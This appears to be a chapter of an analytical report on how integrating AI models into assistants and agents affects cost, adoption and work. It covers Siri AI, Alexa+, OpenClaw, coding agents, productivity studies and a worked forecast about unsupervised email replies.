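An agent rereads its context at every step, so long jobs cost disproportionately more than short ones. Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and request take up *b* tokens, each step adds *g* tokens, and the job takes *n* steps. The model reads

$$nb+g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in all. With 10,000 tokens at the start, 2,000 more per step and 20 steps, that comes to 580,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, the job costs $5.80. At 40 steps it costs $19.60, more than three times as much for twice the work.

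If stored text is discounted by 90%, the 20-step job costs 48 cents for 48,000 new tokens at full price and 53 cents for 532,000 stored tokens at a tenth of that price, or $1.01 in total. The text the model writes costs extra. A user who runs one such job a day would cost the company about $30 a month, which a $20 subscription does not cover.

Measured costs vary just as widely. At about 11 cents for a short desktop task, cost is hardly an obstacle. On the long office jobs of OSWorld 2.0, Simular's agent cost $15.70 a job and completely finished 28.25% of them:

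$$\frac{\$15.70}{0.2825}\approx\$56\text{ per finished job}$$

A skilled person takes about 1.6 hours to do one of these jobs, so the agent costs about the same as someone paid $35 an hour. This comparison excludes the time needed to identify the jobs the agent failed. Cost is probably the easiest obstacle to wait out, because developers can put a cheaper model into the same harness when one becomes available.

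Delay matters more in some products than in others. Few people mind if an agent spends 40 minutes on an expense claim in the background, but people who make a spoken request wait for the answer. Booking Anna's meeting took three runs of the model, so at two seconds a run she would wait six seconds. Older voice assistants could set a timer almost at once because they matched a phrase to a fixed command and ran no large model.

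### Apple's two attempts at a new Siri

In June 2024 Apple promised a Siri that could find things in a user's messages and mail, understand what was on the screen and take actions across apps. In March 2025 it postponed these features. Bloomberg reported that month that a senior Siri manager, Robby Walker, had told staff they worked properly between two-thirds and 80% of the time. Even at 80%, someone making five requests a day would average one failure a day.

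Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, later explained that Apple's first version added tool calling to the original Siri, as 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* reports. He said that his team had it working but that it did not deliver the experience they wanted, so they rebuilt Siri from the ground up on new models. Given Walker's figures, the first version may have worked less well than this suggests. TechRadar's *We tore it to the ground* (2026) fairly objects that a company with Apple's experience might have foreseen what a real AI assistant would need.

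Some of the models in the new version came from outside Apple. Fortune mentions a January 2026 agreement to bring Google's AI to Apple's products, and The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) describes a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Requests go to a model on the device, to Apple's private servers or to the Gemini model. Apple (2026) introduced the new version as Siri AI on 8 June and released it on 14 September, 27 months after the original promise.

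Even then, many people could not use the new Siri. It launched as a beta for devices set to English and needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later. TechRadar's *If you installed iOS 27 expecting Apple's new Siri* reported that new users were stuck on a waiting list. In June, Apple said Siri would not be available in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements. It can search other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Apple's search index. Early reviewers liked it but were not amazed. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it "a much better Siri" after a month with a test version, and Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, used the headline "practical but plain".

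Apple's first attempt added tools to an existing assistant, which makes it close to a pure test of integration, and it failed. By the time Apple released Siri AI, ChatGPT had been reading Gmail for a year and Gemini had been searching its users' mail and photos for eight months, so the failure doesn't show that the product needed a new invention. Other companies had models good enough for much of the job, which Apple apparently lacked. Its second attempt changed the models and the surrounding software together, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. The case supports a weaker form of the premise, that known engineering is enough once the underlying model is reliable.

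### Alexa+ and the burden of existing users

Amazon had less excuse for delay because it had invested heavily in Anthropic, and its new assistant, Alexa+, uses Anthropic's Claude as well as Amazon's own Nova models. The release still took more than two years. Amazon demonstrated a conversational Alexa in September 2023, announced Alexa+ in February 2025, began admitting users gradually that spring, and opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026.

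Rohit Prasad, who then led Amazon's work on general AI, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that invented answers had to be "close to zero", and that people underestimated how many services were already connected to Alexa. Invented answers are a fault of the model, which a harness can only partly correct. The connected services are an integration problem. Alexa already controlled lights, locks and alarms through fixed commands that had worked for years, and Amazon had to let a language model operate them without making them slower or less dependable. If the new version mishandled one alarm in fifty, it would be a worse alarm clock than the old one, even if it was better at conversation.

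Apple and Amazon also had hundreds of millions of devices in use, so even a rare error would have reached many people. A new product has no existing users to disappoint. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, spread within weeks in early 2026. Its users decided for themselves how much of their mail and files to give it access to.

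## What integrated products have done to daily use and work

The final claim in the case for integration is that people will do a task more often and in new ways if it takes less effort. OpenClaw is a useful test of this because nobody trained a new model for it.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wanted an AI agent he could reach through a messaging app. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* that he built the prototype in an hour. He published it in November 2025. The agent, OpenClaw, runs on the user's own computer and sends its requests to another company's model, such as Claude, a GPT model or DeepSeek.

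When a user messages OpenClaw in WhatsApp or Telegram, the harness gives the model the message along with its notes about the user, kept in ordinary text files, and any useful "skills", which are pages of instructions for doing particular jobs with particular tools. The model then reads mail, runs commands or operates a browser through the usual tool-call cycle, and replies in the same chat. OpenClaw also runs the model at set intervals to check whether anything needs attention, so the agent can message the user first. Early users had it manage their email and deal with awkward websites. One person mentioned in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* planned to give the agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit.

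At the end of January 2026, Steinberger announced that the project had drawn 2 million visitors in a single week and had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code (quoted in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)*, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars less than three months after the first version. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 370,000 by August.

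A star takes one click and does not show that anyone installed the program. Auto-GPT, the unreliable agent of 2023, also passed 100,000 stars within weeks. Downloads indicate use a little better, though they include updates and automatic installations. The software company MindStudio reports that OpenClaw's weekly downloads fell to about 835,000 in May and later climbed to 4.7 million. But *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports, based on Google search data, that public interest had "cooled off substantially" from its March peak by the end of August. Both could be true if fewer newcomers were looking up OpenClaw while existing users kept reinstalling it, but nobody has published a count of weekly users.

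The public catalogue of skills grew and slowed in much the same way. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that it grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days, a net gain of about 349 a day. Over the next three weeks, to mid-July, it gained about 133 a day. The top tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads, so most skills probably reached few people.

It was also hard to know which skills were safe. About 78% had neither a star nor a comment, and 85% of the readable ones contained text suggesting access to resources such as files, passwords or the command line. Three automatic security scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills they all covered. In a sample that two reviewers checked by hand, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that deserved a closer look.

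### How much the models contributed

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In OpenClaw, where it could also run commands, script applications and read the built-in skills, it completed 73.7%. The skills accounted for most of the advantage. On tasks that no skill covered, most models did worse in OpenClaw than with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard alone.

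Written instructions and a command line produced a large gain with no change to the weights. But the model mattered too. GPT-5.4 scored 58.4% in the bare set-up, 19 points above Opus 4.6. The open InternVL models could not write tool calls in the format OpenClaw needs, so the harness did not help them.

Auto-GPT had run a similar loop on GPT-4 three years earlier. Developers had since trained their models heavily on tool use, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same week that Steinberger published his program. OpenClaw therefore seems to have needed better models than GPT-4. Once models were good enough, one person could build it before Apple or Amazon had finished rolling out their new assistants.

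### What OpenClaw's users reported

Ma and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April 2026. A language model picked out the first-person accounts, identified what mattered most to each writer, and recorded whether the writer got it. This left 73,093 posts.

| What mattered to the writer | Share of posts in which the writer got it |
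|---|---|
| What the agent could do on its own | 77.3% |
| Seeing and approving what it did | 53.9% |
| Cost | 47.9% |
| Reliability | 46.9% |
| Control over what it could reach | 44.4% |
| Being able to use it at all | 42.8% |

When users described a benefit, they usually said that the agent had freed them from doing something themselves, and seldom that it had done the work better. Many kept giving it more access. But they had to check the results, because a run could end with the work incomplete. One user broke the set-up almost daily by making casual changes to it. After repeated failures, people tended to keep the agent and ask less of it.

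Users also ran up costs without noticing. One user had been paying for "48 heartbeats a day", the agent's half-hourly checks for anything to do. At 10,000 tokens a check and $3 per million input tokens, the standard price of Claude Sonnet at the time, that comes to $1.44 a day, or about $43 a month, for checks that mostly find nothing. The fix is simple once somebody notices the problem, but an assistant is supposed to remove this kind of chore.

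Reddit posters are not typical users. Some of them posted many times, and people whose agent works without problems have less reason to write. OpenClaw's users were also unusually technical. One of its maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who could not run a command line. The August version has a chat window in the browser, much like ChatGPT's, which is meant to widen the audience.

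### Coding agents

Programming agents have changed daily work more than any other connected product. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, and METR (2026) estimated that a year later it accounted for about 4% of all commits (saved sets of changes to a project) on GitHub. OpenAI's Codex, which launched in April 2025, had more than 2 million weekly users by March 2026.

A programmer who gets code from a chatbot has to copy it into a file, run it, and paste back any error message. Claude Code can open the files and run the program itself, which saves dozens of these exchanges in an afternoon.

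Newer models probably explain most of the growth since then. Claude Code did no better than a basic loop in METR's comparison, so its more elaborate features cannot explain much. Meanwhile, models went from solving under half of SWE-bench Verified to solving nearly all of it. Programmers could already give a model a command line in 2023, but far fewer would have let it work there unsupervised.

The 4% figure is good evidence that many people use the tool, but a poor measure of how much they gain. A commit can be one corrected word or a thousand new lines, and an agent may split a job into more commits than a person would.

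### Use of assistants and use of their connections

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 800 million a year earlier. Companies publish much less about how many users have connected a mailbox or calendar. For example, the 98-fold rise in ChatGPT users' MCP calls was published without the number of users who made the calls.

The best figures on feature use come from OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026). Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. More than four-fifths had therefore tried each feature, though some may have done so only once. All three are built into the product, whereas connecting outside data takes an extra step and often an employer's permission, so presumably fewer people have done it.

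OpenAI also found that Plus subscribers in the leading countries used advanced tools, including data analysis, connected apps and Codex, two to four times as much as those in the median country. Use of voice, image generation and search varied much less between countries, which suggests that people everywhere take up the features that need no preparation.

### OpenAI's overhang and Evans's reply

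OpenAI's main evidence for a capability overhang compares Plus subscribers by their use of reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself before replying. The 95th-percentile subscriber used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the median subscriber. That last figure compares an average with a median, and a few very heavy users can pull an average far above the median.

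Reasoning tokens are a weak measure of what people get from a model. If Anna asks when her boiler guarantee runs out, the right answer may take very few tokens, and asking a harder question would not have helped her more. An agent that keeps repeating a failed action uses many tokens and achieves nothing. A better model may need fewer tokens for the same job, so use would appear to fall when the model improved. ChatGPT can also adjust automatically how long it reasons, so the count partly reflects OpenAI's settings.

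A sevenfold gap does not show that the median user is missing anything, just as the typical reader isn't necessarily missing out because the heaviest readers get through many times as many books. To show an overhang, OpenAI would have to find people who were still doing tasks by hand that ChatGPT could do well.

OpenAI acknowledges that its measure is an imperfect proxy and says it probably understates the gap, because it leaves out the most expensive plan and direct access to the models. But OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion, since it uses the same document to promote OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, and to argue that countries should use AI more. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, blamed the way people use the models, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). He said workers give AI tasks that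 are too small, such as a simple search, or far too big.

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans blames the same gap on the product. He calls talk of a capability gap a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit (a product people want enough to keep using). Only 5% of users pay, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. If people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, Evans argues, a better model may not help them. They may not know what to type into an empty text box, or a chatbot may be the wrong form for what they need.

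Evans stretches the numbers a little when he describes these users as coming a couple of times a week at most. The limit of a thousand messages a year works out to 2.7 a day, which leaves room for a modest daily habit, and many of these users must have joined partway through the year. Still, unlike OpenAI's explanation, his offers a remedy other than telling people to try harder. The success of ChatGPT's plain chat box supports his explanation, as does the rise in MCP calls while OpenAI was changing how users find connected tools.

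He is sceptical about connections too. Instacart makes all its profit from showing advertisements, so it has little reason to become an invisible service behind someone else's assistant. Real purchases also soon run into exceptions that need the shop's own screens and a human decision. If he is right, the connections that last will mostly be to a person's own mail, files and calendar, where no business loses advertising income.

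### Effects on work

The strongest workplace result comes from a study of an old model. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an assistant gradually, starting in late 2020. The assistant followed each chat, suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and workers could ignore it. The study compared workers who had the assistant with those who did not yet have it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

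An early GPT model was therefore enough for a real gain once it appeared where and when workers needed it. The developers had also tuned the system on customer-service conversations to favour the habits of the best workers, so the gain did not come from integration alone. The job also suited the model unusually well because exchanges were short and many problems recurred.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a broader test, because it adds a model to the email, documents and meetings that office workers already use. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave it to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms and followed both halves for six months. Access reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. If all of this effect came from people who used Copilot in most weeks, those people saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. Workers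 with access also finished documents somewhat faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly.

Access seems to have turned only about 36% of workers into regular users (1.3 divided by 3.6), even though the tool was built into programs they opened every day. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, but random assignment and automatic activity records make the result more trustworthy than a survey of satisfied customers. The result does not show what people did with the hours they saved.

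*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) examines whether chatbots affected the pay and hours of Danish workers. It links official employment records to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including customer support, programming and teaching, conducted in late 2023 and 2024. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour of a 37-hour week. The records showed no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

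An hour a week is close to what Copilot saved on email, so these two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. A saving that small would hardly show in wages, which many employers adjust only once a year. Part of the difference between 3% and 15% is probably because most of the Danish workers used a chatbot in a separate window, whereas the support workers had one built into their main task.

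All three studies are about models that few people would choose today. METR has tried to keep its measurements current. In its first trial, experienced programmers chose tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

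| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

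A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 9.5 hours each and the other three to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 72.5, a saving of 27.5%. If the developer submits only the first seven jobs to the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

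METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, but it cannot say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyzed the data using deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of about 20%. Other problems are harder to correct. For example, some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so the time a task took no longer measured their effort.

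The change from 2025 to 2026 cannot all be due to better integration, because the models also improved a great deal. METR also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Even so, some developers turned down paid work on tasks they chose themselves because they would have had to do half of it without AI, so their habits have changed. One of them compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

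### Whether a small saving in effort changes habits

*Cheaper/faster/easier makes for step changes* makes the best case that integration changes daily use. The essay describes a home-made system for taking notes by voice. Its author used to take out a phone, open an app, find the right page and type. Now the author says a wake phrase and dictates the note, and a model files it and can find it again later. The author estimates that taking a note became about 20 times easier and that the number of notes rose from none to 20 to 30 a day. Even a small model such as Claude Haiku can do most of the work.

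This could happen because people write a note only if it takes less time than the thought is worth to them. Suppose a person has 25 thoughts a day, each worth about 20 seconds of effort to record. If a note takes a minute, the person writes none of them, but if it takes three seconds, the person writes all 25. Cutting the time only to 30 seconds would change nothing. The jump depends on the thoughts being worth roughly the same. If some were worth two minutes, the person would already have been writing those down, and use would have risen more gradually as notes became quicker to write.

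This is one enthusiast's report, and it leaves out the time spent building the system. A better test came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and made ChatGPT switch to reasoning automatically. Users had previously picked a reasoning model from a menu, which took a couple of clicks. Sam Altman said the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and of Plus users from 7% to 24%. But the new model may also have contributed to the increase, and many of these people had not formed a habit, because ChatGPT chose reasoning for them.

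For jobs more complicated than a note, the effort of asking is only part of the cost. The user may have to check the result, and sometimes repair it:

$$\text{effort}=\text{asking}+\text{checking}+(\text{chance of an error}\times\text{time to repair it})$$

Suppose Anna needs two minutes to book a meeting by hand. Asking the assistant takes ten seconds, checking its work takes another ten, and a wrong booking takes ten minutes of apologies and rearranging to fix. With a 5% error rate, using the assistant takes her 10 + 10 + 0.05 × 600 = 50 seconds on average. With a 20% error rate, the lowest a Siri manager reported for Apple's abandoned version, it takes 140 seconds, which is longer than booking by hand. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% therefore saves 90 seconds, while making the request easier can save at most ten.

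Easier access changes habits when errors are rare or cause little trouble, as with notes. Programmers can often find an error by running a test and undo it with one command, which may be why coding agents spread so quickly. Many OpenClaw users had an agent that was easy to ask but took a lot of work to supervise, and their complaints about reliability and hidden costs fit this explanation. Copilot's results fit it less well, because a bad email draft is easy to discard, yet most workers with access did not become regular users. Some of them may not have had much email worth delegating.

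### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that products can work well and still spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. Faster invention does little to speed up the reorganisation, because a hospital or a bank still has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, retrain its staff and gather evidence that a system is safe. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because the large gains came from rebuilding factories around them.

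Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring change by the number of users. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

In the Copilot trial, workers given the assistant changed how they handled their own email and documents, which they could do alone. There was no significant change in meetings, which depend on other people too.

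Programming is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will be adopted slowly. Within a year of its first release, Claude Code accounted for about 4% of GitHub's commits, and by early 2026 some experienced developers would not work without such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that programmers were always going to adopt AI quickly, because they choose many of their own tools and can test the results immediately. But that answer weakens their argument considerably, because answering a private email or finding an old receipt doesn't need a committee's approval either, and most everyday uses of an assistant are closer to those tasks than to running a hospital.

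The American survey, the Danish records and the Copilot trial are also getting old. They measure chatbots and drafting tools from before agents could reliably carry out a long task, and they show that organisations had changed little by 2024. A company that now gives its staff an agent able to finish a two-hour job has a stronger reason to reorganise than one that was saving each person an hour of email a week.

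## How to forecast the effect of the next integrations

Forecasting what the next connected assistants will change requires estimating when ordinary people will get a feature and how much of its benefit better models would have brought them anyway. The following five steps cover both.

1. List the parts the feature needs and check that each already works in some product. If one is missing, somebody has to invent it, and past launch dates are a poor guide.
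2. Check whether skilled users have already combined the parts. If they have, the combination is possible and at least some people want it.
3. Estimate the delay to a mass product from how long similar features took.
4. Estimate how many people will use it, preferably from features that needed the same effort and trust.
5. Subtract what better models would have delivered by the same date.

### A forecast about email

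One example forecast, made in December 2026, is that by 31 December 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will report that at least 10 million people a month let its assistant send email replies that they have not individually approved.

The forecast requires an assistant that answers email while the user isn't watching. ChatGPT already has the necessary features, since it can send email, start a task when a message arrives, and keep notes on the user's preferences. But in OpenAI's example of a task started by email, it only summarises an announcement. A company might withdraw one of these features after a security scandal, so 95% seems a fair probability for this step.

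OpenClaw's early users, who were technical and fairly forgiving, have already used it to manage their email. Yet fewer than half of those who cared most about reliability got it. Because models are improving fast, there is perhaps an 80% chance that routine email replies will be reliable enough for everyone else by late 2027.

Four earlier launches suggest a delay of 10 to 29 months. Developers had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before the product appeared. ChatGPT took ten months to go from reading Gmail to sending it. Siri took 27 months from announcement to release, and Alexa+ took 29 months from its first demonstration to general release in the United States.

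Five more delays come from *Digital Personal Assistants* (Colberg, 2023), an essay published on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Colberg, a programmer, listed five upgrades that would turn a chatbot into a personal assistant and thought they could all be built with the technology available then.

| Colberg's upgrade | A product that had it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past conversations | ChatGPT's saved notes, April 2024 | 13 months |
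| Any tool, plugged in as needed | Model Context Protocol, November 2024 | 20 months |
| Access to the user's own data | ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connection, August 2025 | 29 months |
| Any interface, including messaging apps | OpenClaw, November 2025 | 32 months |
| Acting without a request | ChatGPT tasks started by an email, August 2026 | 41 months |

Partial versions of several arrived sooner, so a more generous judge would shorten some of these delays.

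The deadline is 25 months after OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and four of the nine delays were shorter than that. The list omits features that companies abandoned, so it overstates the odds. But poor reliability caused some of the long delays, and this step assumes that the replies are reliable. Three companies are also competing, and only one of them has to launch for the forecast to come true. A probability of 60% is therefore reasonable.

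Ten million users is under 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion, but the feature may not go to everyone at first. ChatGPT's Gmail connection went first to subscribers on the most expensive plan. If about 5% of users still pay, a subscription feature would be available to 60 million people, and one in six would have to switch it on soon after launch. In the Copilot trial, about 36% of workers became regular users, but their employers had supplied the tool and it did not answer mail unsupervised. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Here too, people would need time to change their routines after the system works. It is hard to justify putting the probability of reaching ten million users above 25%.

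Finally, the company has to publish the number. Companies seldom publish figures for connections, though one with 10 million users would have a figure worth advertising.

| Step | Probability, if the steps above succeed | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| The parts stay available | 95% | 95% |
| Routine replies are reliable enough | 80% | 76% |
| One of the companies launches by the deadline | 60% | 46% |
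| Ten million people a month use it by then | 25% | 11% |
| The company publishes the number | 50% | 6% |

So a launch has a fair chance, but a reported 10 million users has only a small one. Two people who agree on every line of the table could still seem to disagree if one said "46%" and the other "6%".

All the percentages are judgments, and long chains like this tend to come out too low, because forecasters forget that one piece of good news can raise several of the probabilities at once. An early, successful launch, for example, would make both wide use and a published figure more likely. A final estimate of 10% rather than 6% would be defensible, but anyone who said 50% would need to explain which of the percentages was badly wrong.

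### Converting a better harness into months of model progress

The last step needs a common unit for harnesses and models, and time is a convenient one. Suppose a harness multiplies a model's time horizon by *g*. Better training also lengthens time horizons, which double every *D* months. After *t* months they have grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*D*, so the harness is worth the *t* at which that factor equals *g*:

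$$2^{t/D}=g\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=D\times\log_2(g)$$

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, put *D* at about 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. If a harness lets an agent finish jobs half as long again, *g* is 1.5:

$$t=3.6\times\log_2(1.5)=3.6\times0.585\approx2.1\text{ months}$$

A developer who needs three months to build that harness would get a bigger improvement by waiting. The two gains add up if the harness helps the next model just as much, which would keep its users 2.1 months ahead, but that lead disappears if the next model can do the same things unaided.

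The answer depends heavily on *D*.

| Gain in time horizon | *D* = 1.8 months | *D* = 3.6 months | *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 times | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 times | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 4 times | 3.6 | 7.2 | 14.0 |

METR's older estimate was that time horizons double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks for 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

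The pace could also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If research doubled in speed again, *D* would fall to about 1.8 months and a harness would gain half as much time.

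For an assistant that handles mail and forms, *D* may be longer than 3.6 months. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in other work. The same harness would then be worth more months of progress in office work than in software development.

Recent surprises are a poor guide to *D*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of being under 40. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for the model released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) judged the forecast much too conservative, although the new estimate had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment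 and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours. That figure comes from new, harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast now looks fairly accurate.

Even an exact value of *t* measures ability, not usefulness. METR (2026) cautions that people can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than a model's 50% time horizon, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out.

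### Why the formula fails for private data and permissions

The factor *g* is the time horizon with the integration divided by the time horizon without it. For a question about Anna's boiler guarantee, a model with no access to her files has a time horizon of zero, because it cannot finish even the shortest version of the task. Dividing by zero leaves *g* undefined, so *t* cannot be calculated either. The same is true when the model lacks permission, as with Ben's invitation.

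When a model lacks access, a forecaster should therefore look at negotiations, security reviews and court cases instead of *D*. Once the model has access, the formula is useful again for forecasting the effect of improvements in how well it uses what it can see.

If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow about 12-fold in the 13 months before the email forecast's deadline, so a cleverer harness would add little that better models won't provide anyway. But only the user can give permission to send replies they haven't seen.

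That permission may be worth surprisingly little. Suppose someone spends an hour a week answering 30 routine messages, at two minutes each. If the assistant drafts the replies and the user takes 20 seconds to approve each one, the hour falls to 10 minutes. If the assistant also sends them, the user spends only three minutes a week looking through them afterwards. Drafting, which existing connections and better models already allow, saves 50 minutes, and the new permission saves another 7.

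For 10 million users, those 7 minutes add up to about 1.2 million hours a week. But a user who had to spend ten minutes a week fixing one bad reply would lose more time than the permission saved. Users who realize this will keep approving drafts, which is another reason for the low figure in the adoption step.

### Three years of harnesses or six months of models

In 2025, commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about how large *g* can get. Some held that people consistently underestimate existing models by testing them in poor harnesses. They pointed out that companies built Claude Code and the code editor Cursor because the program around a model matters. Sceptics doubted that the best harness available in three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model. They noted that Claude Opus 4 had scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line, not far below the 74% scored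 in a fuller set-up, and that METR's tuning of its agents had achieved much less than OpenAI's further training.

By the formula, six months of progress multiplies the time horizon by 1.8 if the doubling time is seven months, and by 3.2 if it is 3.6 months. To match that faster progress, three years of work on harnesses would have to more than triple the same model's time horizon. METR compared Claude Code with a basic loop and found a factor close to 1, so on programming the evidence strongly favours the sceptics.

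Forecasters have less evidence outside programming. One commenter argued that models make odd mistakes in experiments such as running a simulated vending business largely because few people have worked on those harnesses and developers have trained models less for such tasks than for programming. Anthropic had similarly blamed many of its model's errors in running a small shop on missing tools and instructions. Nobody in the discussion had measured *g* for that kind of work, which is closer than programming to what an everyday assistant does.

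A third possibility was to use far more computing power for each answer. One of the sceptics guessed that this might make abilities available 6 to 12 months sooner, but would cost too much to be practical for most purposes.

### SaferAI's projection

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos, working with the non-profit SaferAI, tried to turn individual gains into a yearly trend. They were worried about stolen or openly published models, which become more capable over time as people add tools and other enhancements, so their question was close to asking what a frozen model could do. They started from the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected and added some of their own.

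They first scaled down gains that applied to only a few kinds of task. They estimated that adding a web browser helped as much as using about 20 times the training compute for answering questions, but only 8 times for an average task. They then guessed how well enhancements combine. Searching stored text resembles browsing, so they counted only part of its gain, multiplying by 2^0.2 instead of 2. This raised the total for tools from 8 to about 9. Toolformer had a gain of 7, and multiplying by 7^0.3 raised the total to 16.

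They did the same for prompting, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training. To combine the five totals, they sorted them from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

$$C_0\times C_1^{\,0.6}\times C_2^{\,0.36}\times C_3^{\,0.216}\times C_4^{\,0.13}$$

By late 2023 the five totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. This formula combines them into about 45,000 times the training compute. The largest total, 169, came from further training such as InstructGPT. With only tools and harnesses, the formula gives about 230 times.

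The fitted trend was a factor of 10 a year, but it depended heavily on the exponent.

| Exponent for combining categories | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times |
| 0.45 | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 40 times |

Lifland and colleagues considered all four exponents defensible and concluded that the data were insufficient. Almost no published research tested how enhancements combine. In their one good example, LATS and the simpler ReAct loop together gained slightly more on HotpotQA than the product of their separate gains, which surprised them because they had expected LATS to replace ReAct. Newer enhancements also tended to use more computing power per answer, which accounted for part of the trend.

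For a frozen model, the most serious problem is that each new technique tends to appear on a newer model, so we can't tell from the trend whether returns on any single model are running out. Lifland and colleagues expected that returns would eventually run out. They thought it practically impossible for enhancements to make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap the gain on that task at under 10,000 times. The combined figure of 45,000 is for an average task, not competitive programming, but the fact that it exceeds this cap suggests that the exponents are too high.

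They recommended experiments that keep the model fixed, and forecasts of raw scores instead of compute-equivalent gains. Both recommendations still seem right. The supposed trend of ten times a year is not a sound basis for a forecast.

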